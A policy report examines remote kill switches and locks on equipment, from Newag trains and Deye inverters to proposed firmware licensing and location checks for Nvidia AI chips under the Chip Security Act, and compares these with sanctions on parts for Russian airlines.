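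According to this account, the locks affected only lawful users. Lower Silesian Railways had bought its trains, and SPS had won the repair work in a tender. Passengers lost their trains because of a dispute over who should repair them.

Newag denies that it programmed its trains to stop in rival workshops. It accuses SPS and Dragon Sector of unlawfully interfering with the software, and says this could endanger passengers. The technical evidence favours the researchers. They used their analysis to get the trains running again, which would be hard to explain if the analysis were wrong, and Poland's national computer emergency team considered their conclusions trustworthy. It is harder to prove who added the conditions and why.

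Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023) reports that Newag threatened the researchers with legal action in December 2023. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) dates the Warsaw case that followed to July 2024. By March 2026, Newag was demanding more than 6.4 million zloty in the Warsaw case for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in a second suit in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. According to Spider's Web, the defendants include individual researchers, and security specialists regard the suits as an attempt to intimidate them. Poland's competition office has opened an inquiry into Newag's market practices.

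The copyright claim could matter to anyone who removes a lock from a chip. European courts have allowed people to analyse a program to correct errors, and Newag argues that SPS and Dragon Sector went beyond what the law permits. A Polish hospital that hired engineers to unlock its servers could face the same argument from a chipmaker. The operator of the 10,000 H100s has less to fear, because Nvidia would first have to find a court in the host country willing to hear the case.

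### Why a lock stops the wrong machines

A train that has stood still for weeks may be in a rival's workshop or waiting for a part. An inverter missing from an approved list may be a forbidden import, or the list may be wrong. When only a small share of machines is in forbidden hands, even a low error rate can stop many lawful ones.

Suppose that a million AI chips are in use and that 10,000 of them belong to forbidden users. A test recognises 95% of the forbidden chips but also wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. It would stop

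0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500 forbidden chips

and

0.01 × 990,000 = 9,900 lawful chips.

More than half of the stopped chips would then be lawful, even though the test is right about 99% of the time. If the test wrongly flagged only one lawful chip in 10,000, it would stop 99 lawful chips, and a support desk could probably handle that many.

A list of serial numbers avoids most of these errors when the chips are stolen or smuggled, as it would for Agrotek's machines. It works less well against a data centre that rents out its chips, because a serial number identifies the chip, not its user. If Nvidia could disable the 6,000 H100s that serve the Chinese developer, the operator could move the developer to the remaining 4,000, and the hospital group would lose its computing even though Nvidia had disabled exactly the chips it meant to.

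Mistakes would also be expensive. If a wrongful lock stopped 4,000 chips for 16 days, as long as the Costa Rican owner says he waited, the operator would lose about $3.1 million in rent at $2 an hour per chip. The wait could be longer for an operator on the Entity List, because Nvidia might need a licence from BIS before sending the code to unlock the chips.

### Blocking the maker's commands

John Deere's machines report their positions over a mobile network, so they stay connected after being stolen. An H100 has no mobile connection, so a data centre's staff can block messages between the servers and Nvidia while tenants keep using the chips. Some owners of Deye inverters kept their power because their devices were offline.

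A maker could try to get around this by hiding a radio in the equipment. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in an article reprinted by TechCentral, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Utilities usually install firewalls to stop inverters communicating directly with China, and a hidden cellular radio could bypass them. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. A data-centre operator who expected sanctions could have his servers searched for such radios, and finding even one would alarm Nvidia's other customers.

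The Polish trains are a better model for disabling a disconnected cluster. If the researchers are right, the software needed no command from Newag, because it could count the days and use GPS to find the train's position. GPS reception is poor inside a data centre, but a chip could count hours of use instead, or stop working when a permission expired, as under offline licensing. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch. The Dutch company ASML can reportedly disable some of its chipmaking machines remotely.

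Removing a lock from an H100 would also be harder than freeing the trains was, because the chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. This makes a lock more useful against a determined developer, but if the lock is a mistake, the hospital group can turn only to Nvidia.

### How buyers and governments reacted

Four days after the shutdown, two of Deye's competitors, EG4 Electronics and its partner Luxpowertek, issued a statement promising customers support, transparency and reliable products. Both stood to gain from a comparison with Deye, and the shutdown had made that comparison easy to draw.

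The shutdown also gave governments an example of what they already feared. EUISS's *The dragon in the grid* (2026), from the European Union's security think tank, discusses Chinese inverters under the heading "Controlling the on-off switch". In July 2026 the American telecoms regulator stopped authorising new models of foreign-made inverters unless the defence or homeland security department approves them. The FCC's notice (2026) quotes a finding that foreign firms could "turn off the inverters", but does not name Deye. It also cites spying, cyberattacks and the lack of a secure American supply, so the Deye case was at most one reason among several.

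In August the FCC narrowed the ban to inverters designed to work with the public grid. Wilcox's *FCC Tightens Focus Of Covered List Entry For Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* explains that officials thought the failure of other inverters would usually cause only local harm. That is reasonable for protecting the grid, but a household that depends on a single inverter would lose all its power if that inverter failed.

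Americans may keep the foreign inverters they already own, and authorised models can receive software updates until at least January 2029, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters To The Covered List* (2026). Owners need these updates to fix security flaws, but a maker could use the same updates to add a lock. The government therefore still has to trust foreign makers with the inverters already installed in the United States.

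Newag seems to have lost much less business. In January 2026 the Polish region of Lesser Poland ordered seven more Impuls trains for 382.6 million zloty, according to Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026). The framework agreement for the order dates from September 2024, nine months after the researchers' findings became widely known. PKP Intercity, the national long-distance operator, is buying 35 hybrid trains from Newag for 3.36 billion zloty, according to Railway News' *PKP Intercity Orders 35 Hybrid Units for €798M Poland* (2026). Railways have few manufacturers to choose from, so they may keep buying from one they distrust. These orders cannot show whether Newag lost others, or whether buyers now demand more control over the software.

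The Melitopol story was good publicity for John Deere because the lock worked against thieves. It also reminded farmers that someone else could stop a machine they had paid for. Many already had reason to worry, because Deere had for years restricted independent repairs and threatened workshops with legal action, according to Spider's Web.

Nvidia's customers are more like Newag's than Deye's, because they can't easily find an equally good product elsewhere. Most would probably keep buying after a remote shutdown in a haven country, at least for a few years. But a government planning a national data centre would have a strong reason to pay for a second supplier, even if it had never rented a chip to a Chinese company.

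## Licences in firmware and location checks for AI chips

Offline licensing could stop a chip even if its owner disconnects it from the internet, because the chip's licence would expire. Nobody appears to sell AI chips that work this way yet. In early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are but would not require anyone to disable them.

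### What a licence contains

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of offline licensing simple enough to add to existing chips through a firmware update. It develops an idea from two January 2024 reports, one by Aarne and colleagues and one by Kulp and colleagues.

Each licence is a small file for a single chip. A regulator would decide who gets licences, and Nvidia could deliver them. Petrie would not leave the decision to Nvidia, which might fear bad publicity from refusing a customer.

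| Part of the licence | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Device ID | Stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips |
| Licence number | Lets the chip refuse a licence it has already used |
| Allowance of clock cycles | Limits how long the chip can run |
| Regulator's signature | Shows that the regulator issued the licence and nobody has altered it |

Petrie puts the regulator's public key in the firmware that Nvidia signs, so an operator cannot substitute its own key and write its own licences.

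### From start-up to halt

A chip with this firmware would go through the following steps each time it started:

1. It completes secure boot, then looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the device ID is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature is genuine.
3. If no licence passes, it sends an error message and refuses to compute until the operator supplies one that does.
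4. If a licence passes, it permanently records the number and adds the allowance to a meter. The operator can then use the chip normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, which is a plausible speed for an H100, it would last

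10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

Each chip would need about 54 licences a year, or about 536,000 for the operator's 10,000 chips. Software could handle most of this. An operator with disconnected chips could email their device IDs to the regulator and carry the licences in on a memory stick.

In the simplest licensing scheme, a chip loses the rest of its licence when it powers off, so a hospital that shut its server down every night would use up a licence a day. The safest place to record used licences is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can burn only once, and Petrie thinks an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence took one fuse and the chip had 100, a chip that never stopped could run for 680 days, but the hospital's would run out of fuses after 100 days. A larger allowance per licence would help the chip that never stopped but not the hospital's.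 Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new request at each start and wait for a signed reply, which needs no fuses but makes every restart depend on the regulator.

The length of a licence also determines how quickly a regulator can stop a chip. Suppose that each licence lasts T days and that the operator may hold k unused licences for each chip, as well as the one in use. Once the regulator stops issuing licences, the chip can run for at most

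(k + 1) × T days.

If the regulator's own service breaks down, a lawful owner with a full stock can keep a chip running for at least

k × T days.

With four spare licences of 6.8 days each, the Chinese developer would have up to 34 days of computing left, and the hospital group could keep running through a 27-day failure at the regulator. A regulator that wants to protect hospitals against its own failures for a month must therefore also leave its target about a month of computing. Withholding licences would still take effect far faster than update denial. To stop operators from building up a larger stock, Petrie suggests that the regulator issue new licences to a chip only after receiving signed proof from the chip that it has used its old ones.

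### Why only updated chips would obey

The design requires a chip that runs only signed firmware and memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite. It also needs rollback protection, a counter in the chip that can only go up and that records the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. Without this counter, an operator could remove the licence requirement by reinstalling older firmware that Nvidia had also signed.

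Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 chip, lists secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the H100 has the essential features, though the brief doesn't show how much protected memory is free. Extra meters and tamper-evident packaging would make the design safer, but he does not consider them essential.

Rollback protection works only after somebody has raised the counter. Nvidia could raise it in the factory for new chips. A chip already in a data centre has to receive the new firmware first, and the owner has to raise the counter as part of the update. Until then, the chip has no meter and needs no licence.

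Petrie suggests that a government could require owners by law to install the update, BIS could make it a condition of easy approval for future purchases, and Nvidia could make it a condition of the warranty. These measures would work on a company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. The operator of the 10,000 chips might accept the update if it hoped to expand, but would be unlikely to if it expected no more American supplies, because its H100s would keep running indefinitely on their existing firmware.

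### Blocking the serial numbers of smuggled chips

A government may want to stop only the chips it knows are in the wrong hands. Nvidia could put a list of forbidden serial numbers in new firmware, so that a listed chip would not start. Offline licensing would make that firmware list unnecessary, because the regulator could withhold licences for those chips.

Neither method works on a smuggled chip that stays on old firmware. The people who hold such chips have no warranty to lose and no hope of approval from BIS, so they have the least reason to install the update. If lawful owners installed it and smugglers' customers did not, the licences would at first restrict only lawful chips. They would cover a larger share of smuggled chips as old chips wore out and as new AI software came to require drivers that work only with the new firmware.

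The maker also has to know which chips are missing. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a recent case in which Bloomberg reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped them to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte could trace the servers once reporters had found them, but its sales records alone would presumably still have shown a Malaysian buyer.

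Petrie proposes unannounced inspections, which could find some missing chips sooner. The regulator would then stop issuing licences for any chip that the owner could not produce. Host governments might also help. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, so that Malaysia can prevent unauthorised re-exports.

A list of serial numbers can harm innocent buyers even if every chip on it was once smuggled. If a university bought second-hand boards in good faith and Nvidia listed them a year later, the university would lose that computing capacity, much as owners of grey-import inverters lost their power. A regulator would need a quick way to hear such complaints and would have to decide whether an innocent buyer may keep a smuggled chip.

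### Disagreement about how soon it could work

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a team could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that chipmakers could deploy it within a year. He called the estimate rough because the details of chip designs are secret.

Later assessments are more cautious. Ansari rates on-chip operation counters as needing research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He cites Barnett and colleagues, who put on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" for the same reason.

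Much of the gap comes from what each design has to withstand. Petrie's firmware version counts clock cycles, which every AI chip can already do, and he accepts that someone with the right equipment could attack the chip physically. Ansari considers meters that would have to hold out against a hostile government. One design Ansari describes, a later one by Petrie, spreads 10,000 small off-switches across the chip, each checking licences independently. They would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but they would have to be built into new chips. Another design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but gives an attacker a single target.

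Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can see that someone has tampered with it. This is a sensible standard between countries that admit each other's inspectors, but it does little about an operator whose government would turn them away.

Nvidia has some experience of restricting chips after selling them. In 2021 it limited how fast some of its GeForce gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more of them would go to gamers. By May 2022 miners had software that defeated the limit completely.

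Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build than this limiter, because a licence does not have to distinguish one kind of work from another, and that may also make it easier to defend. But the miners were trying to recover part of the income from cheap cards, while a developer facing the loss of 6,000 H100s could afford a team of specialists and might have a government's help. The limiter's defeat is a reason to doubt any estimate that covers only the time needed to write the firmware.

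### China's complaint about the H20

These proposals affected Nvidia's sales before anyone had built them into a chip. In July 2025 the US government let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with export controls. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely.

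Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and in early August it said in a published statement that they had no kill switches and should not have any. It argued that a hidden control would help hackers. The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence for its suspicion, and China had a commercial reason to raise it, since companies that avoided the H20 might buy from Huawei.

Even if Nvidia's chips have no kill switch today, as the company says, a buyer might worry that one could be added later. If Petrie is right about the H100, a firmware update that only Nvidia can sign could add something close to one. A Chinese buyer could protect itself by refusing updates, but it would miss security fixes and new features. Nvidia could promise never to sign such an update, but the US government might order it to.

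### Nvidia's location software

By 2025 Nvidia was also offering customers optional software, Fleet Intelligence, that could help show where their chips were. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive Jensen Huang testified in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the program lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them.

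According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program on each server to read data about the chips and send it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program cannot send commands to the chips, so Nvidia could not use it to stop one. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that Nvidia judges a chip's location partly from how long messages take to travel.

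Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the program is free. Nvidia markets it mainly as a way to monitor the health of large numbers of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia had fought proposals for tracking hardware, saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." The new policy does not strictly contradict this, because customers install the program themselves and can read its code, though the difference may matter little to a neocloud that no longer has a choice about installing it.

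The program covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold for data centres. Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must install it, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to neoclouds that refuse, but this would again not affect companies that buy from smugglers.

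It is also less reliable on older chips. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the program includes a cryptographic check that the components are genuine and correctly configured. TecnoAndroid does not list this check for the H100's generation. Nvidia would therefore have to rely more on what the servers report about themselves for the operator's 10,000 chips.

### Measuring distance by time

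Designers of location checks prefer to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message rather than rely on GPS. A computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the signal has had to go both ways, so the chip's distance from the landmark server is at most

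(t ÷ 2) × 200 = 100 × t kilometres.

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and a chip in Kuala Lumpur, a little over 300 kilometres away, answers in 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because it could mean that the chip is far away, the network is busy or the cable takes a long route. A regulator can treat a fast answer as good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one only as a reason to ask questions. The check also assumes that the private key has never left the chip. Anyone who had copied the key could answer from Kuala Lumpur on behalf of a chip in Shanghai.

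Even a perfect check would not reveal who rents the operator's chips. Nvidia has relied on warnings to deal with tenants. According to Tom's Hardware, it told neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49% of their business. That share would still put this operator far above the November threshold.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, the first version of the bill, dates from 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected that an early version would also have ordered officials to study ways to slow chips down or shut them off.

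Later versions do the opposite. The fullest recent text is Representative Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed on 28 June, which would add the Act to the House defence bill. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country that Commerce names.

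Despite its name, the mechanism can be outside the chip. Commerce could accept regular audits at the customer's site, or timed messages to a landmark server. If an American company controls, operates and repairs the chips, Commerce could also accept periodic statements that all of them are accounted for, made by an American company or another company it trusts. These statements would suit American cloud companies in Malaysia. A Malaysian competitor that runs its own servers would more likely face audits or location software.

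Huizenga's text also provides that nothing in it may be read as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Offline licensing would surely count as such a mechanism too, since a chip without a licence does not function. The Act also may not be read as requiring location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

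FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group which supports the Act, wrote in a summary of the March version that this protection "ensures" that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The June wording is narrower. Under it, no one can argue that the Act orders Commerce to require kill switches, but it does not forbid them, and it leaves Commerce's other powers under export-control law unchanged. A later administration that wanted licences in firmware would have to rely on those powers, and might well face a lawsuit.

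The Act would cover chips already abroad only if they moved again or if something else counted as a transfer. BIS counts a forbidden change of use as a transfer under the November rule. If it did the same under the Act, an operator that took on a Chinese tenant might need a security mechanism for chips it installed years earlier.

Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, and that an operator who knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment in time. Commerce could address this by making the visits unannounced, which the word "periodic" does not rule out. Rehman also objects that the main deadline has grown from 180 days to a year. She disclaims any legal expertise, but neither objection requires much.

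The duty to report problems also seems to have weakened. The March text that Rehman quotes would have required Commerce to issue a rule that "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" that duty. Without it, a company could run the required checks, find that 500 chips had stopped responding, and not tell BIS unless asked.

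### The defence bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0. Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By July it was due to go into the Senate's version of that bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

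On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence package. Maggie Eastland reported this for Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the negotiations, who said the bill had undergone "minimal changes". Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Huizenga's version is therefore a good guide to the law that may follow, but the wording could differ, including on kill switches and reporting.

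Congress could still drop the measure at a late stage. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to drop another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. Nvidia's influence seems weaker now. Huang had only recently returned as chief executive after eleven days out of the job, and senators questioned him about smuggling on the day Scott gave his approval.

The package would also include the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. Depending on their wording, these provisions could settle some doubts about whether BIS had the power to issue its November rule.

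If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026 with Huizenga's deadlines, Commerce would have to report on suitable mechanisms by about July 2027, propose rules by about September and finish them by December. It would then have until the end of 2028 to assess improvements, and up to two more years to require any. Chips exported before the first rules took effect would not be required to have a mechanism.

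### False alarms, stolen keys and attacks

Location checks are cheap by the standards of the chip trade. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would require ten more employees at BIS and cost the agency $12 million up to 2031. The estimated cost to companies of supplying information is below $214 million a year, the level at which Congress treats a burden on business as large.

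BIS's ten new employees cannot follow up many false alarms. Suppose a million chips, installed eight to a server in 125,000 servers, have to answer regular messages. If 1% of the servers wrongly fail the check each month, BIS will receive 1,250 false alarms, or 125 for each new employee. If one server in 1,000 does, each employee will have about 12. Huizenga's text would give companies a reasonable time to investigate a failure before they had to report it, which should prevent most false alarms caused by busy networks.

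If a location check raises a false alarm, a lawful owner loses some time and may get a visit from an auditor, but the chips keep working. If a regulator wrongly withheld a licence, the chips would stop. A breakdown of the licensing service could stop every licensed chip that ran out of spare licences, whoever owned it. At $2 an hour each, a million idle chips would lose $48 million in rent a day, and patients might be harmed if a hospital relied on the chips. The service would therefore be an attractive target for criminals, or for a government that wanted to harm American technology companies and their customers at once.

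Someone who stole the regulator's private signing key could write valid licences for any chip, and the regulator might not notice until a chip it had cut off was found running. Nvidia could replace the key through new firmware, but the people using forged licences would refuse to install it. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two out of three, so that a thief would have to steal two keys. If the regulators belonged to different governments, two of them would also have to agree before any chip received a licence, which could reassure host countries and make it harder for the United States to act alone.

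Nvidia's own signing key is even more dangerous, because whoever holds it can sign firmware that has no licence check. But Nvidia already has to protect that key, and offline licensing would mainly increase the reward for stealing it or for bribing an employee who can use it.

An attacker without keys would have to defeat the meter or the halt on the chip itself. A software flaw is the greatest danger, because an operator could exploit it on all 10,000 chips at little cost. Nvidia could fix the flaw in a later version, but chips that never installed that version would remain vulnerable. Petrie therefore recommends outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws.

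Physical attacks have to be repeated on every chip, which he expects to be expensive and unreliable. They may still be worth the money. An H100 rented at $2 an hour earns $48 a day, so an attack costing $5,000 a chip would pay for itself in about 104 days if it worked every time. To deter a commercial operator, the cost of an attack, including the chips destroyed in failed attempts, would have to exceed what the chip could earn in the rest of its life. A developer with state support might pay even more, particularly if it could not replace the chips.

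The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's wider objection is that any required mechanism gives attackers something new to exploit. This objection is much stronger against a mechanism that can stop a chip than against one that only reports on it, and an audit adds no software. A read-only program with published code can still leak information about a data centre, which is a concern for a hospital or a defence ministry, but a fault in it should not shut the data centre down.

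Location checks would help investigators learn sooner which chips had gone missing and from which customer. That could have been useful with the servers in Shanghai, and it would make it harder for smugglers to supply their buyers. Offline licensing would also make it possible to stop a diverted chip within weeks, without a network connection or the host country's help. For the next few years, however, it would apply mostly to new chips with lawful buyers, and chips that had already been diverted would keep working.

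Those lawful buyers would have to judge whether they could depend on a foreign regulator for every week of computing. Petrie thinks chipmakers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers they must now refuse. Huizenga's text would have Commerce consider looser export controls for countries that receive chips with security mechanisms. Such a bargain might appeal to a country that cannot otherwise get advanced chips, but one that can already buy them freely would be giving the United States new power over its hospitals and companies. China's reaction to the H20 suggests how a wary government might respond.

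## Spare parts denied to Russian airlines

A machine that its maker cannot switch off still wears out and needs parts. In early 2022 the United States and the European Union stopped the supply of parts and repairs to Russian airlines, which flew mostly Boeing and Airbus jets. Four years later the airlines still carried about 90% as many passengers as in 2019. But almost a fifth of the largest carriers' aircraft were idle in summer 2026, about twice the normal share.

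### The bans of 2022

The Carnegie Endowment counts 1,290 civilian aircraft in use in Russia in late February 2022. Foreign companies built 70% of them, and those aircraft handled 95% of the country's air traffic.

On 24 February, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS began requiring a licence to send aircraft and parts to Russia. On 2 March it withdrew an exemption that would have let Russian-controlled aircraft fly to Russia from abroad without a licence. These controls cover American aircraft and foreign aircraft with more than 25% controlled American content, including some Airbus jets. Boeing also stopped supplying parts and technical help on 2 March, and European restrictions applied to Airbus.

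The airlines also lost technical support. Flight Safety Foundation's *Regulators' Obligations for Compliance and Safety in an Era of Sanctions* (2023) explains that manufacturers are no longer allowed to send them service bulletins, approve unusual repairs or answer technical questions. Western regulators are also barred from giving them airworthiness directives, which are orders to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. American directives are public, so Russian engineers can presumably still read them, but they can't ask Boeing how to apply one to a damaged wing.

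Russia's government changed its rules to keep the jets flying. In March it let airlines put leased aircraft on the Russian register without the owners' consent. Leasing companies had impounded only 77 aircraft by then. In May it began accepting parts approved by any country's aviation authority and stopped requiring the maker's paperwork and software updates.

BIS then issued the same type of denial order that had halted ZTE within weeks. It issued the first three on 7 April, against Aeroflot, Azur Air and UTair, and added orders against Nordwind, Pobeda, S7 and Ural Airlines later that year. None of these airlines stopped flying. Unlike ZTE, they already had the machines they needed and could postpone some repairs.

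### Aircraft that nobody may service

On 18 March 2022 the U.S. Commerce Department's BIS published a list of nearly 100 aircraft that had apparently entered Russia in violation of the EAR, so General Prohibition 10 applied to them. *Commerce Department Identifies Commercial and Private Aircraft Exported to Russia* warned that "any person anywhere—including within Russia" risked prison, fines or the loss of export privileges for servicing or refuelling one without authorisation.

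The list gives each aircraft's operator, type, tail number and serial number. The tail number changes when an aircraft moves to another country's register, but the serial number stays the same. One Aeroflot Boeing 777, serial number 65308, had the tail number VQ-BFK on the first list. In an update that April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added the aircraft's new Russian tail number, RA-73158, beside the old one.

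Publishing the list matters because General Prohibition 10 depends on what a person knows. Before the list came out, a fuel company in Antalya could plausibly say it knew nothing about a particular jet's export history. Afterwards, both the company and an American investigator could look the jet up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Takes Enforcement Actions Against Three Russian Airlines* (2022) made the risk more concrete by naming places the airlines had flown to and from, including Istanbul, Dubai, Delhi and Beijing. Foreign repair shops have the most to lose because they need American parts for all their other customers.

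The Commerce Department claimed that international flights on the listed aircraft were "effectively grounded". Russian airlines still carried 27.4 million international passengers in 2025, though that figure does not show which aircraft they used. The airlines also had trouble with double registration, because even China and Turkey refused aircraft registered in two countries at once, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Aeroflot bought ten of its leased 777s. Buying a jet can settle who owns it and where it is registered, but does not by itself resolve an export violation.

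The prohibition also applied to the leasing companies that owned the jets, which needed permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to move them out of Russia. In its update of 30 March, BIS added 73 aircraft to its list and removed 12 that it had authorised to return to their owners. By November 2022 leasing companies were suing their insurers for about $8 billion over the aircraft still in Russia.

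BIS could publish a list of AI servers like its list of aircraft, but the server list would expose fewer companies to penalties, because servers don't need refueling in other countries as aircraft do.

### Passengers and aircraft since 2022

| Year | Passengers on Russian airlines | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Over 120 million | Full support from makers |
| 2022 | About 15% fewer than in 2021 | Owners impound 77 jets, and Russia re-registers the others |
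| 2023 | More than in 2022 | Parts arrive through third countries |
| 2024 | 111.6 million | 34 of 66 Airbus neo jets idle in November |
| 2025 | 108.9 million | 1,088 of 1,135 officially in operation in October |
| 2026 | Over 80 million by 20 October | 130 of 673 at the largest airlines idle in June |

The passenger totals for 2024 to 2026 come from Rosaviatsia, the Russian air transport agency, as reported in www1.ru's *Russian airlines' passenger traffic decreased by 2.7% in 2025* (2026), Interfax's *Russian airlines see overall passenger traffic fall 2.5%* (2026) and Vedomosti's *С начала года российские авиакомпании перевезли более 80 млн человек* (2026). Passenger traffic fell in 2025 for the first time since 2022.

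Russian officials disagree about why passenger numbers fell by 2.7 million. The transport ministry blamed the lack of new aircraft and the retirement of old ones. A deputy head of Rosaviatsia blamed airspace restrictions, which the war has made frequent, and put the resulting loss at about 660,000 passengers, according to TASS (2026). That is only about a quarter of the fall. Airlines filled about 90% of their seats, which also suggests that they were short of aircraft rather than customers.

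Russian airlines used their limited aircraft on routes with higher fares. In 2025 they carried 3.8% fewer domestic passengers and 1.6% more international passengers. Interfax's *Российские авиакомпании на фоне дефицита самолетов сокращают перевозки внутри РФ* (2026) cites the Russian airlines' association, which attributes this shift to the aircraft shortage. Maintenance costs rose 14.8% in the first nine months of 2025, and the airlines' operating profit fell 30.4%. Foreign airlines, which could still buy new jets, carried 21% more passengers to and from Russia that year.

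The official estimate of how many Russian airliners are idle is much lower than the newspaper Kommersant's. Vedomosti's *«Аэрофлот» перевезет 55,4 млн человек в 2025 году* (2025) quotes the head of Rosaviatsia as saying that 1,088 of the main airlines' 1,135 aircraft were in operation, which leaves 4% idle. Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026) reports that Kommersant used flight-tracking data and other sources to check which aircraft were flying in June 2026, and found 19% idle at the 11 largest airlines. The dates and airlines differ, but an aircraft waiting months for an engine could easily be counted as operational in the official figure, so Kommersant's method is the better guide to how many can carry passengers.

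About 10% of aircraft are normally out of service in summer, which would be 67 of these 673, so about 63 more than normal were out of service. Some of those 63 might have been idle for reasons other than a lack of parts, since Russia was also short of jet fuel.

Rosaviatsia's head argues that Russian repair centres have kept the fleet from shrinking as much as his agency forecast in 2022, according to TASS's *Российские авиакомпании в 2026 году могут перевезти 110,4 млн пассажиров* (2026). He seems to be right about the fleet as a whole, but large long-distance jets have done worse. Verkkouutiset's *Viranomaiset myöntävät* (2026) reports that fewer than 60 of the remaining 93 were in use by February 2026, close to the 52 that the transport ministry had expected for 2030.

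### Parts from the Emirates, Turkey and China

A Reuters analysis of customs records, reprinted by Cyprus Mail (2023), found that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts still reached Russia between May 2022 and June 2023. The shipments included landing gear, cockpit displays and cabin pressure valves as well as coffee makers and toilet seats. They came through middlemen in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, China, Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan. Reuters counted only direct shipments to airlines and their maintenance units, so the true total was probably higher.

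The Finnish broadcaster Yle examined a longer period, from February 2022 to September 2024. It found about 4,000 shipments of Boeing and Airbus parts worth up to €1 billion, according to AirData News. More than 360 companies took part, and about a third of the exports came from the United Arab Emirates. Yle's monthly average is lower than Reuters's, but the two counts differ too much in method to show that the trade declined.

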